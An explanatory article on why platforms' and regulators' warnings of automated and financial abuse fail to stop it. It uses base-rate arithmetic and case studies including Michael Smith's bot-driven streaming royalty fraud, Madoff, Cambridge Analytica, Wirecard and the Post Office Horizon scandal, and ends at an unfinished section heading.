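# Why platforms' early warnings of automated abuse fail to trigger effective action

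## What is an early warning of automated abuse, and what can happen to it?

Automated abuse is the use of software to break a service's rules at scale. Examples include bots that play the same songs around the clock, networks of fake accounts, and scam advertisements that a program places by the thousand. The abuser seldom needs to hack anything. Most entries in OWASP's *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a catalogue from a software security non-profit, concern functions that work as intended, such as opening an account or clicking on an advertisement. The abuser performs them thousands of times to stock up on accounts, earn money from false clicks or push up some metric. Each act on its own looks like something a customer would do, so the first sign of abuse is usually an odd pattern that doesn't prove abuse.

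Meta (2026) estimates that about 5% of Facebook's daily active users in the last quarter of 2025 were fake accounts, and it acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts that quarter. Not all of them did harm, since the definition in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes a personal profile made for a pet.

A flag is a recorded suspicion about an account or an activity. An early warning is a flag that exists while the abuse is still running and somebody could stop it. Abuse can continue despite early warnings, as one bot scheme in music streaming did for five years.

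### Who raises a flag

Most early warnings come from software. Meta found 99.9% of the fake accounts that Facebook removed in that quarter before any user reported them, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026). That share covers only removed accounts, so fake accounts that nobody caught do not lower it. Meta also removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), caught a smaller share of them, 92%, before anyone reported them.

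The remaining flags come from people. Workplace fraud is a different kind of wrongdoing, but it gives some idea of how much people notice. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 workplace frauds by the association of certified fraud examiners, found that tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds and that more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). Business partners see parts of a scheme that the platform cannot, such as the bank account that receives the payouts. Users complain, and researchers and journalists publish what they find. Police inquiries are also flags. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, advises that a bank should review a customer's account after receiving a grand jury subpoena about that customer,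 though the subpoena alone does not oblige the bank to report anyone.

How soon a platform reviews a flag can depend on who raised it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires platforms to give priority to notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies that a national regulator has approved. The European Commission expects their notices to be more accurate than an average user's (*Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*). The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who keep sending plainly unfounded ones.

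### From signal to referral

Suppose a streaming service's software has a rule for accounts that play music more than twenty hours a day. An account that exceeds this threshold produces a signal, and the software records a flag. A badly chosen threshold misses the abuse it was meant to catch. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter catches only cash transactions above $10,000 a day. US banks must report large cash transactions, and people who want to avoid those reports tend to stay slightly under that sum.

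Next, software or staff sort the flags by how serious and credible they look. A reviewer then studies the account's history and its links to other accounts, and looks for an innocent explanation, such as the account belonging to a café. In banking, an inheritance or the sale of a house can trigger the same alerts as a crime. For this reason, a US bank's 30 days for filing a report start when a review concludes that a payment is suspicious, not when software flags it.

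The reviewer may also question or test the suspect. TSPA, the professional association for people who do this work at technology companies, calls the test "checkpointing". The user must show an identity document, take a selfie or solve a puzzle to get back into the account. Asking a question takes less effort, but somebody has to judge the answer. In *Suspicious Activity and Criminal Violations* (2004), the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, told its examiners not to simply accept bank officers' explanations that appeared unreasonable. Asking also alerts the suspect that somebody is watching. US banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported a transaction.

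Someone then decides whether to act on the flag. The evidence threshold is how probable abuse must be before the service permits a given action, and it can be lower for a mild step than for a ban. A reviewer who cannot decide alone can escalate the flag by passing it to someone with more authority, information or power to act. FFIEC expects a bank to give one person or committee the final decision on whether to report, and to record the reasons either way. However, NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that regulators encourage but do not require a record when the bank decides against reporting, and that a short statement is enough in most cases. A warning that a bank drops may therefore leave very little record.

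If the decision goes against the account, the service can impose sanctions such as ranking the user's material lower in searches and recommendations, cutting off the user's earnings while leaving the account open (demonetization), or banning the account permanently. While the inquiry continues, it can also take a reversible interim measure, such as holding a payment. TSPA describes a similar practice called greylisting, which places weak or temporary limits on something suspicious that nobody has confirmed as harmful.

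The penalised user can usually appeal. On some platforms the person who made the report can also appeal, most often because the platform took no action, according to TSPA's *User Appeals*. In the EU, reporters have a right to appeal, which EU DisinfoLab (2022), a non-profit that studies disinformation, tells users about in its guide to the new law. A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide and cannot bind the platform.

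The last step is a referral, a report about a user that a company makes to police or another authority on its own initiative. TSPA's *Law Enforcement Referral* stresses that banning the user does not replace a referral. For many kinds of harm, no law requires a company to tell anyone. But an EU article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. US banks have a much wider duty. They must file a confidential suspicious activity report with the authorities when they suspect crime involving more than certain sums, and in return a safe harbour prevents customers from suing them over the report.

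### How warnings fail

Sometimes nobody reads the flag. When the US Treasury's financial crimes office penalised HSBC's American bank in 2012, it found that the bank's department for suspicious activity was so short of staff that thousands of alerts lay unprocessed. It also found that staff often cleared alerts "without adequate review". CliftonLarsonAllen (2018), an accounting firm, quotes the penalty document in training slides for bankers.

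People outside a platform cannot tell whether a flag went unread or was read and rejected. In 2017, several users said they had reported Toy Freaks, then one of YouTube's 100 most viewed channels, for disturbing videos aimed at children, and that YouTube had taken no action. YouTube removed the channel after news outlets covered the story. TSPA's account of the case does not establish whether YouTube's reviewers had missed the reports or had seen them and disagreed.

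A reviewer may read the flag, ask the suspect about it, hear a denial and close the case. Another reviewer may stay suspicious but decide there is no proof, then close the case anyway or leave it waiting for evidence that nobody is assigned to find. These two endings can look alike in a case log, although the first reviewer no longer suspects abuse and the second still does but takes no action. US banks have less excuse for the second ending, because FFIEC tells them that they don't need to confirm the underlying crime before they report, since investigating it is the police's job.

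Other flags do lead to action, only too little of it. A warning, or the removal of a few songs, may cost the abuser less than the scheme earns in a week. In TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, choosing the wrong action is an error in its own right, separate from acting against the wrong person. Banks face the same trap when they file report after report on one customer and keep the account open. FFIEC wants senior managers and lawyers to review such accounts, with written criteria for closing them. (Police sometimes ask a bank to leave an account open, so an open account is not always a sign of neglect.)

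Even a ban can fail, because the abuser can return under another name. The industry calls this recidivism, and software makes it easy. Every day, Meta blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts.

### How much a flag is worth

A service produces a false positive when it treats an innocent account as abusive, and a false negative when it treats an abusive account as innocent. With a given detector, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

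Error rates are easy to misread because they depend on what the errors are divided by. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the company's enforcement precision on Facebook, the share of its actions that were correct, at about 91% in mid-2026, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta had reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Both can be true because the first error rate divides mistakes by the actions Meta took, while the second divides them by everything users posted, nearly all of which Meta left alone.

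How much to trust a single flag depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are abusive. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the account is abusive than if it is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the streaming service has 10,000 accounts and 100 of them are bots. The twenty-hour rule catches 90 of the bots, but it also flags 3% of the 9,900 innocent accounts, which is 297 accounts where a café plays music all day or someone forgot to turn off a speaker. Of the 387 flagged accounts, 90 are bots, so a flagged account has only a 23% chance of being a bot, even though the likelihood ratio is 30 (90% divided by 3%). Odds give the same answer faster. The odds that an account is a bot start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio makes them 30 to 99.

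Now the reviewer finds that the account shares a payment card with forty others. If that is ten times as common among flagged bots as among flagged innocent accounts, the odds that the account is a bot rise to 300 to 99, a probability of about 75%. The comparison has to be among flagged accounts because both clues can have the same innocent explanation. A chain of cafés, for example, would play music all day and also pay for every branch with one card. A reviewer who treats the two clues as unrelated may count that explanation twice as evidence of guilt.

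The base rate does as much work as the evidence. Here is the same twenty-hour rule on services with more bots and with fewer:

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 285 | 61% |
| 100 | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.9 (on average) | 300 | 0.3% |

The spread in the table is realistic. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) assumes that about 5% of accounts on a very large platform are abusive in some way, and argues that accounts of people who sexually abuse children are probably rarer by orders of magnitude. A detector that works tolerably on common abuse will overwhelm its users with false alarms when the abuse is that rare.

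Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found false-alarm rates only slightly better two decades later, with most systems still wrongly flagging around one harmless event in a hundred. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they only later traced these to the base rate. They still preferred having analysts sift through extra false alarms to risking a missed attack. That preference is reasonable when a false alarm takes an analyst ten minutes to check, but harder to defend when a flag alone is enough to freeze a musician's income.

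### What case histories leave out

Most neglected warnings become public because harm followed, and a prosecutor or reporter went back through the files and found the flag. Nobody goes back through the files on a harmless case like the café. Case histories therefore cannot show how many similar flags the staff were right to drop, and without that number nobody can work out how often such a flag means abuse. The fraud examiners' figures have the same gap, because they show that tips uncovered 43% of the frauds studied but not what share of tips turned out to be true. Schemes that nobody discovered are also missing, as are most of those that a service shut down in the first week.

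Appeals do not fill the gap, because people who appeal differ from the others a decision affects. Regularly re-reviewing a sample of decisions is a sounder method. TSPA says this takes a lot of reviewers' time but is the simplest way to get rigorous data. For dropped warnings, the sample would have to include decisions to do nothing, which organisations are least likely to have recorded.

Hindsight distorts the cases that do surface. An investigator who opens the file on one of the 90 bots sees an account that played music all day and night, so the reviewer who closed it looks foolish. But at the time, that reviewer had 387 such files, and about three in four were for innocent accounts. FFIEC allows for this by asking bank examiners to focus on whether a bank has a sound process for deciding, and not to criticise a bank that followed its process and filed no report, unless the failure is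 significant or there is evidence of bad faith. An outsider studying a past case can similarly ask whether anyone read the flag, what they checked, and who had the power to act. Failing to act on repeated flags is harder to excuse than failing to act on the first, provided that each flag rests on new evidence, because each then raises the probability that the account is abusive.

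## How did one bot scheme survive five years of warnings?

From about 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used bots to play songs he owned on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, and collected the royalties. The first company to suspect him wrote to him in March 2018. Five years later, in March 2023, the organisation that distributes one kind of songwriting royalty for US streaming services stopped paying him.

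Most of the public record of these warnings comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), which quotes Smith's emails and the companies' messages but does not name the companies. On 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to one of its three counts, conspiracy to commit wire fraud. According to CMU, a music trade publication, he told the judge that he "knew that it was illegal to lie to get money". His plea admits the conspiracy, but no trial tested the individual emails and conversations, so their details remain the prosecutors' allegations.

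### Where the money came from

A streaming service sets aside a percentage of its revenue for rights holders to share in proportion to their streams, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Songwriters have one pool, which reaches them through bodies such as the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a US non-profit. Performers and record companies have another, and their money usually passes through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to the streaming services.

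Suppose a pool holds $1 million and listeners play 200 million songs. Each play earns half a cent, so a singer with two million plays gets $10,000. If bots add 20 million plays, each play earns about 0.45 cents, the singer gets $9,091, and the bots' owner gets $90,909. The service still pays out $1 million, plus a little extra if the bots' subscriptions raise its revenue.

The singer would probably blame the missing $909 on a slow month. Smith's lawyers argued at sentencing that his scheme had no real effect on any artist or songwriter, but prosecutors and industry groups disputed this (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The arithmetic supports the prosecutors, because a loss shared by thousands of musicians still adds up to what the fraudster takes, even if it is hard for any one of them to notice.

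### Smith's own figures

On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bots, for a total of 1,040. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, so together they could produce 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that came to $3,307.20 a day, $99,216 a month or $1,207,128 a year. These were estimates, and he may have received less.

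A single bot would thus bring in about $95 a month. Smith kept the cost per bot down by buying family plans, which are cheaper per user than individual subscriptions.

A bot that played 636 songs a day, one at a time, would have had two minutes and sixteen seconds for each and could hardly have paused. A rule against accounts that play for more than twenty hours a day should have flagged it. Linking the bots to one another was harder. Smith registered them under false names and routed their connections through different virtual private networks, which hid that they all ran from his home. He also told a payment company that dozens of invented people were his employees, and it supplied debit cards in their names. A reviewer looking for many accounts on one card would have found nothing. According to the indictment, he spent $1.3 million of the royalties on funding these cards from 2020 to 2023.

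### Why he needed so many songs

Streaming services also look for songs with implausible numbers of plays. If all of Smith's bots had played one song, it would have gathered 241 million streams in a year, as many as a worldwide hit. Spread over 10,000 songs, the same plays come to 66 per song per day, and over 100,000 songs to fewer than seven. Plenty of legitimate songs get seven plays a day, so the likelihood ratio of such a number is close to one, and a reviewer learns almost nothing from it. Smith understood the risk of concentrating plays, writing in May 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

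(The indictment exaggerates the effect. It says that a billion streams spread over tens of thousands of songs would mean only a couple of plays for each. The true figure is at least 10,000, although over several years that is still only a few plays a day.)

Smith's own catalogue was far too small for this. He first used the songs of a music publicist, then tried to sell fake streams to other musicians. In 2018 he turned to the head of an AI music company, who agreed in February 2019 to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month in return for the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue. By June 2019 Smith was reporting 88 million streams in total and income of about $110,000 a month, and he asked for another 10,000 songs to spread the plays further.

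Spreading the plays across many songs hid the abuse from anyone who checked one song at a time, but much less from anyone who added up the plays by owner. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* reports an example from prosecutors, in which bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music in April 2023, nearly nine times the figure for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue. That is about 2.7 million plays a day on one service, four times the daily total he had estimated for all his bots in 2017. Smith's catalogue also looked odd, with song titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artists such as "Calorie Event". CMU considers this kind of fraud the easiest for services to spot in theory, because little-known songs by artists who exist nowhere else suddenly draw large numbers of plays.

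### The warnings and the replies

| Date | Who suspected Smith, and why | His reply | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A Manhattan distributor found that one song fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse | He had "no intentions of committing streaming fraud" and wanted the song released anyway | He was still a customer in October |
| October 2018 | The same distributor had received several reports of abuse from different streaming services | "This is absolutely wrong and crazy!" He asked how to appeal | The distributor said it planned to remove his releases everywhere |
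| March 2019 | A streaming platform concluded that he had committed streaming fraud and told a second distributor | He denied everything to both companies and demanded proof | The platform had taken down his music and, by his own account, withheld money |
| March and April 2023 | The MLC confronted him about fraud | His representatives denied any manipulation and said that he wrote the music himself | The MLC halted his royalties |

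In March 2018, the distributor knew of a suspicious pattern on a single song. Smith's answer was about his intentions and did not explain the plays, but one song is weak evidence, and a distributor might reasonably have waited for more. By October, several streaming services had reported abuse, which was much harder to explain away. The distributor's contract let it decide in its "sole discretion" what counted as manipulation, so it did not have to prove anything to Smith before acting.

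The warnings may have helped Smith adapt. In October 2018, the month the distributor threatened to remove his music, he told two partners that they needed a lot of content with few streams per song, "in order to not raise any issues with the powers that be". He ran his first AI-generated songs through the bots that month, and one partner declared the model proven. In December he wrote that they needed many more songs quickly to get around the companies' new anti-fraud policies.

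When the platform acted in March 2019, Smith complained that it had slandered him and given him no chance to defend himself. He added that he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate". This excuse is hard to refute from streaming data alone, because the data doesn't show who ordered fake plays. His representatives repeated this excuse in 2023, when they told the MLC that the same promoters worked for the major labels.

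The MLC asked how one man could produce so much music so quickly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. A representative replied that Smith was "the 'human' author". Earlier that month, Smith had promised a Florida distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. After the guilty plea, the MLC said that it had "identified the fraud early". The MLC did not exist when the first distributor wrote to Smith, so it may have acted soon after it was set up, but the scheme was about six years old by the time it questioned him.

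Smith's denials explain only part of how the scheme survived. His first may well have worked, since he kept his distributor for at least another seven months. After that, companies threatened to remove his music, took it down or stopped paying him despite his denials.

### Why local action did not end the scheme

The indictment does not record whether the first distributor carried out its plan. Even if it did, a distributor can remove only the songs it delivered. It cannot close bot accounts on a streaming service or stop a musician from signing with a competitor. By March 2019 Smith was working with a second distributor, and by 2023 with the one in Florida. Losing a catalogue would have ruined an honest musician, but Smith could replace his by ordering thousands of new songs a month.

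The platform that acted in 2019 could remove songs and bots, but only from its own service. Press reports identified it as Spotify from the wording of its terms of service. According to Music Business Worldwide's trade report *Spotify*, the company put its share of the alleged $10 million at less than 1%, or under $100,000. If the identification and the figure are right, Spotify contained the fraud on its own service while almost all the money came from elsewhere. Smith reported $110,000 a month about three months after that platform confronted him. AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI music, says Spotify missed the scheme for seven years, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

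The MLC could also block only part of Smith's income. It handles mechanical royalties, which songwriters earn when a service reproduces their songs. Other organisations pay songwriters for public performance, and the money for recordings goes through distributors. Halting mechanical royalties therefore left the other payments in place, and the 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music came in a month when the MLC was already holding Smith's money.

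Each company could act correctly within its own business and still leave the scheme profitable, because the evidence and the power to act were divided among firms. A referral to police could have brought the two together. The indictment mentions no referral from 2018 or 2019, although prosecutors had no particular reason to list one.

### How much he earned after the warnings

The 2024 indictment alleged that Smith obtained more than $10 million, and quoted a February 2024 email in which he boasted of $12 million in royalties since 2019. *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 as part of his guilty plea, and that prosecutors now say he obtained that amount. It is unclear why the prosecutors' figure fell. The forfeiture sum is the safest of the three figures, because Smith accepted it and had an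 obvious motive to exaggerate in the email.

No yearly breakdown is public, but Smith's 2017 estimate allows a rough one. If he earned $99,216 every month from the start of January 2017, which is probably too high for the early months, he would have made about $1.4 million by the first warning in March 2018. More than four-fifths of the total, whether it was $8.1 million or $10 million, would have come later. By the end of March 2019, when two distributors and a streaming platform had all heard or voiced suspicions, he would have made about $2.7 million, with between two-thirds and three-quarters of the money still to come.

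### The sentence, and the controls in 2026

Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum was five years, and prosecutors had asked for nearly four. They stressed that Smith had lied when streaming services queried his conduct, so the old warnings became evidence against him. Cooke describes the case as the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. A Danish court had already jailed a man in 2024 for using bots on 689 tracks, and an appeal court later raised his sentence from 18 months to 24.

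By 2026 streaming services and distributors were using technical checks to detect fake plays and "know your customer" procedures to verify who was behind an account. Identity checks are directly relevant to Smith's methods, since he depended on thousands of invented subscribers. Deezer, a French streaming service, flags AI-generated tracks. Reviewers can use these labels to decide where to look, though a label doesn't show that the plays are fake. Distributors have also shared fraud data through the Music Fights Fraud Alliance since June 2023, according to AI Musicpreneur. That could make it harder for someone caught by one distributor to start again with another.

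In November 2023, Spotify announced that it would charge labels and distributors for each track with flagrant fake streaming, which gives distributors a reason to investigate flags before the platform does. It also said a track would need at least 1,000 streams in twelve months to earn recording royalties. This rule limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays, but it would not have stopped Smith by itself, because at his 2017 rate his bots could have brought about 240,000 songs to that threshold on a single service.

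The record industry still considers the problem unsolved. In March 2026, the week Smith pleaded guilty, Victoria Oakley, head of its global trade body, IFPI, said that streaming services and distributors had the data and leverage to prevent such fraud and "must take decisive action".

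## Why does a suspect's denial so often end the inquiry?

According to prosecutors, Michael Smith responded to accusations of streaming fraud with denials and, in one case, a demand for proof. An honest musician might have written the same emails. Guilty people also have a reason to deny an accusation, because admitting it would cost them the money. If innocent and guilty people deny accusations about equally often, a denial is little evidence either way, and a reviewer who suspected the account before reading it should suspect the account almost as much afterwards.

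### What a denial is worth

The streaming service whose twenty-hour rule flagged 387 accounts, 90 of them bots, could ask the owner of each flagged account about the abuse. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, the owners of 88 bots deny it, and so do 294 of the 297 innocent customers. The other three innocent customers misread the question or confess to end the matter. Bots account for 23% of the 382 denials, the same share as among the flagged accounts before the service wrote.

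Now suppose that 178 of the innocent customers explain that they run cafés and send copies of their leases. The owners of 45 bots say the same and send forged leases. The reviewer can only read the leases, or can look up each café in a public business register and call the number listed there. Two of the bot owners do have a café, so they pass the second check.

| What the reviewer has | Bots | Innocent accounts | Chance that the account is a bot |
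|---|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| A denial | 88 | 294 | 23% |
| A lease sent by the account holder | 45 | 178 | 20% |
| A café confirmed by register and phone | 2 | 178 | 1% |
| No confirmed café | 88 | 119 | 43% |

The lease and the register both show that a café exists, but the register is much stronger evidence because the account holder doesn't control it. A failed check is weaker evidence of abuse than it looks, because more than half of the accounts without a confirmed café belong to innocent people, such as those who left a speaker on.

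A reviewer can check the details in a specific denial, but a general denial gives them nothing to look up. A liar who offers details risks being caught only if someone checks them.

A bare reply helps the reviewer only if innocent customers are more likely to reply than bot owners. That may be true when one person owns a thousand throwaway accounts and doesn't bother to answer a letter about each. If 80% of innocent customers reply and only 40% of bot owners do, a reply halves the odds that the account is a bot, and the probability falls from 23% to 13%. Replies would stop being useful evidence once abusers noticed that any reply kept an account open, because they could use software to write them.

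### How the SEC took Madoff's word

The best-documented case of denials ending inquiries is Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, a fraud that paid earlier investors with money from later ones and did not involve bots. Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, claimed to be trading shares and options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) for his clients, but the trades were fictitious. He confessed in December 2008, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

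The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, had received warnings since 1992. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to learn why it had missed the fraud. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints. One complainant wrote three times, and the 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", gave about 30 reasons for suspicion. In 2004 SEC staff also came across emails from another investment firm, whose employees had worked out from public information that Madoff could not be trading options as he described. The options exchange had too little volume, and nobody could plausibly have taken the other side of such large trades elsewhere. (JPMorgan, his bank, had suspicions of its own.)

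The SEC responded to these warnings with three examinations of the business and records of Madoff's firm and two investigations by its enforcement lawyers. Staff noticed inconsistencies in Madoff's answers. In the 2005 examination he said that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15", according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). He became angry when examiners asked for certain documents. The Independent reported that in 2006 he told the enforcement lawyers his returns came from his "gut feel" for the market.

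A changing story is better evidence than a plain denial. Honest people misremember things, but a broker seldom forgets whether he has any clients, so a guilty broker is much more likely than an innocent one to contradict himself about it. The examiners made the mistake of going back to Madoff to resolve the contradiction. Kotz found that they accepted his answers "at face value" even when they seemed implausible.

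Staff several times considered asking someone else. They could have asked the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records who holds American shares, or the NASD, the brokers' own regulator.

| When | The independent check | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DTC's records of Madoff's shares | Got the records from Madoff instead of DTC |
| December 2003 | A letter asking the NASD for trading data | Drafted it but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
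| May 2005 | A request to Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades for his London brokers | Learned that his account had no recent transactions, and did not contact the British affiliate that Barclays mentioned |
| 2006 investigation | A question to the NASD about his options on a certain date | Learned that he had none, and took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation | A letter to the European firms he supposedly traded with | Drafted it and decided not to send it |

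Madoff's claim to trade in Europe could have explained why American records showed no trades, but European records should then have shown them. During the 2006 investigation, he gave the SEC his DTC account number and assumed that a phone call would expose him, but nobody made the call. He later told the inspector general's office, "I thought it was the end, game over," according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

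In 2009 the inspector general's consultants compared Madoff's paperwork with DTC's records. For 26 January 2005, his paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. DTC's records for the same day showed 90,200, most of which probably belonged to a separate part of his firm that traded on its own account. A gap of almost 400 to one has hardly any innocent explanation, so the DTC record alone would have outweighed everything Madoff said. The consultants could not verify his options trading because the data were incomplete, but the gap in shares made that unnecessary. The SEC had access to the trading data that would have exposed Madoff, while his clients and their auditors did not.

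Kotz found no evidence that bribery, friendship or pressure from senior officials had influenced the inquiries. The causes included the teams' inexperience and the focus of the 2004 and 2005 examinations on front-running (trading ahead of a customer's order). According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, one team may have avoided calling Madoff's clients for fear of disrupting his business, and another believed it might be legally liable if it contacted the funds that invested with him. Asking Madoff carried none of these risks. It also produced an immediate answer that an examiner could record, whereas a request to a third party meant weeks of work and perhaps a complaint from Madoff, who was powerful.

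Each inquiry that ended with Madoff's denial made the next one harder. According to testimony published by the SEC, an enforcement lawyer learned soon after receiving the case that examiners had looked at the same allegations the previous summer and had not referred them. A colleague who knew only this could easily take it as evidence of innocence, although nobody had tested the allegations. Madoff encouraged the same mistake among investors by telling those who hesitated that the SEC had examined him.

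### Facebook and the promise to delete

An assurance about the future, or about something nobody else can see, is even harder to test than a denial. In its complaint against Facebook, the SEC (2019) alleges that a researcher used a personality survey app to collect data on the people who took the survey and on their Facebook friends. It alleges that he then passed information about some 30 million Americans to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, against Facebook's rules. According to the SEC, Facebook settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

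Facebook employees who handled political advertising asked for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica in September 2015 because they suspected it of harvesting user data with software. That December, the *Guardian* reported on a researcher's work for the company. Within days, he and Cambridge confirmed that he had given it personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the data, and Cambridge replied that it had.

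Six months later the researcher contradicted the first account in a signed statement, saying he had also given Cambridge names, birthdays, locations and some of the pages that people had "liked". Cambridge confirmed this in April 2017. Both again said they had deleted everything. By then Facebook knew that their first description of the data had been incomplete, which was a good reason to doubt that they had deleted it. The SEC mentions no inspection of Cambridge's computers. In March 2018 reporters told Facebook that Cambridge had kept the data, and Facebook publicly acknowledged the transfer for the first time. The SEC's case was about what Facebook had told investors, so it did not settle whether the data still existed.

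Asking for a signed statement was still better than accepting an email. People who sign a false statement take a legal risk, and the statement can help convict them later. But that benefit comes after somebody has discovered the truth by other means.

### Wirecard's counter-attack

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspicions of false accounting at the Singapore office of Wirecard, a German payment company. Wirecard denied the report and sued the newspaper. In February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, imposed a two-month ban on new bets on a fall in Wirecard's share price. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several investors for suspected market manipulation.

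BaFin's suspicion was plausible, since short sellers do profit from false rumours about a company. An innocent company might also have sued. A counter-attack is therefore about as uninformative as a denial. But it is more likely to stop an inquiry, because it gives the authorities someone else to investigate and leaves the critics with legal bills.

Asking the banks would have tested both theories. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines, which supposedly held €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money, said that the company was not a client and that the documents naming them were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency days later. That September, prosecutors in Munich dropped their investigation of the journalists.

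A court is still deciding who committed the fraud. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says that he is innocent, that the company's business with partner firms in Asia and Dubai was real, and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge said that extensive inquiries had found no sign of that business or of the diversion, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The assessment was preliminary, and the verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

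### Should a suspect see the evidence?

A suspect who asks for proof leaves a streaming service with two bad options. If the service says it flagged the account for playing music more than twenty hours a day, an honest café owner can explain why, but a bot owner can set the bots to stop after nineteen. If the service refuses to explain, the bot owner can say that there is no evidence, and the café owner doesn't know what to rebut.

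An investigator's question can show a suspect which of his claims is in doubt. In 2004, the SEC found emails containing an argument that Madoff's options trades were impossible. One examiner noticed the problem and wrote a note asking who was on the other side of the trades. Madoff then told the examiners that he had stopped using options after January 2004, and they dropped the subject. His new story contradicted what others had written about his strategy, but it removed the claim that was easiest to disprove.

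A reviewer can avoid some of this by asking open questions first. Asking "Who uses this account, and when?" does not reveal the twenty-hour rule. A café owner's answer should fit the listening data, while a bot owner has to guess what the data show. If the service then penalizes the customer, it can tell them which rule they broke and on which dates without giving the exact threshold. It can also let an appeal reviewer from outside the original team see the whole file.

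The problem matters less when the evidence would be reliable even if the suspect knew about it. The SEC could have told Madoff how it planned to compare his statements with DTC's records, and he still would have had to own the shares to pass.

### When the denials were true

Since denials are such weak evidence, a service might decide to ignore them. The British Post Office did roughly that to the subpostmasters who ran its branches. It wrongfully prosecuted about 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, after an accounting system called Horizon made money appear to be missing, according to STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, was prosecuted in 2006 over a £36,000 shortfall, the BBC reports. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop a theft charge, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Even a confession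 like hers can be weak evidence, because people may confess to reduce their risk of prison.

The public inquiry into the scandal found that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Some of the accused went to prison, and the inquiry concluded that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives. More than 10,000 people are seeking compensation (Scottish Legal News, *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*).

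The belief that the data were always accurate caused most of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year theft causes shortfalls at 10 of 10,000 branches and software errors create false shortfalls at another 50. Only one in six of the shortfalls Horizon reports is then a theft. An investigator who assumes that the software makes no errors will treat all 60 as thefts, and no denial can change that investigator's mind, because the assumption leaves theft as the only explanation.

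The denials were also more informative together than one at a time. One subpostmaster blaming the computer proved little, because a thief might do the same. But when people in unconnected villages described the same fault, their complaints were warnings about Horizon itself. The Post Office could have tested them by checking whether unexplained shortfalls became more common after it installed the system. Staff who treat each denial as a dispute with one suspect will not think to look for such a pattern.

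### Checking both sides

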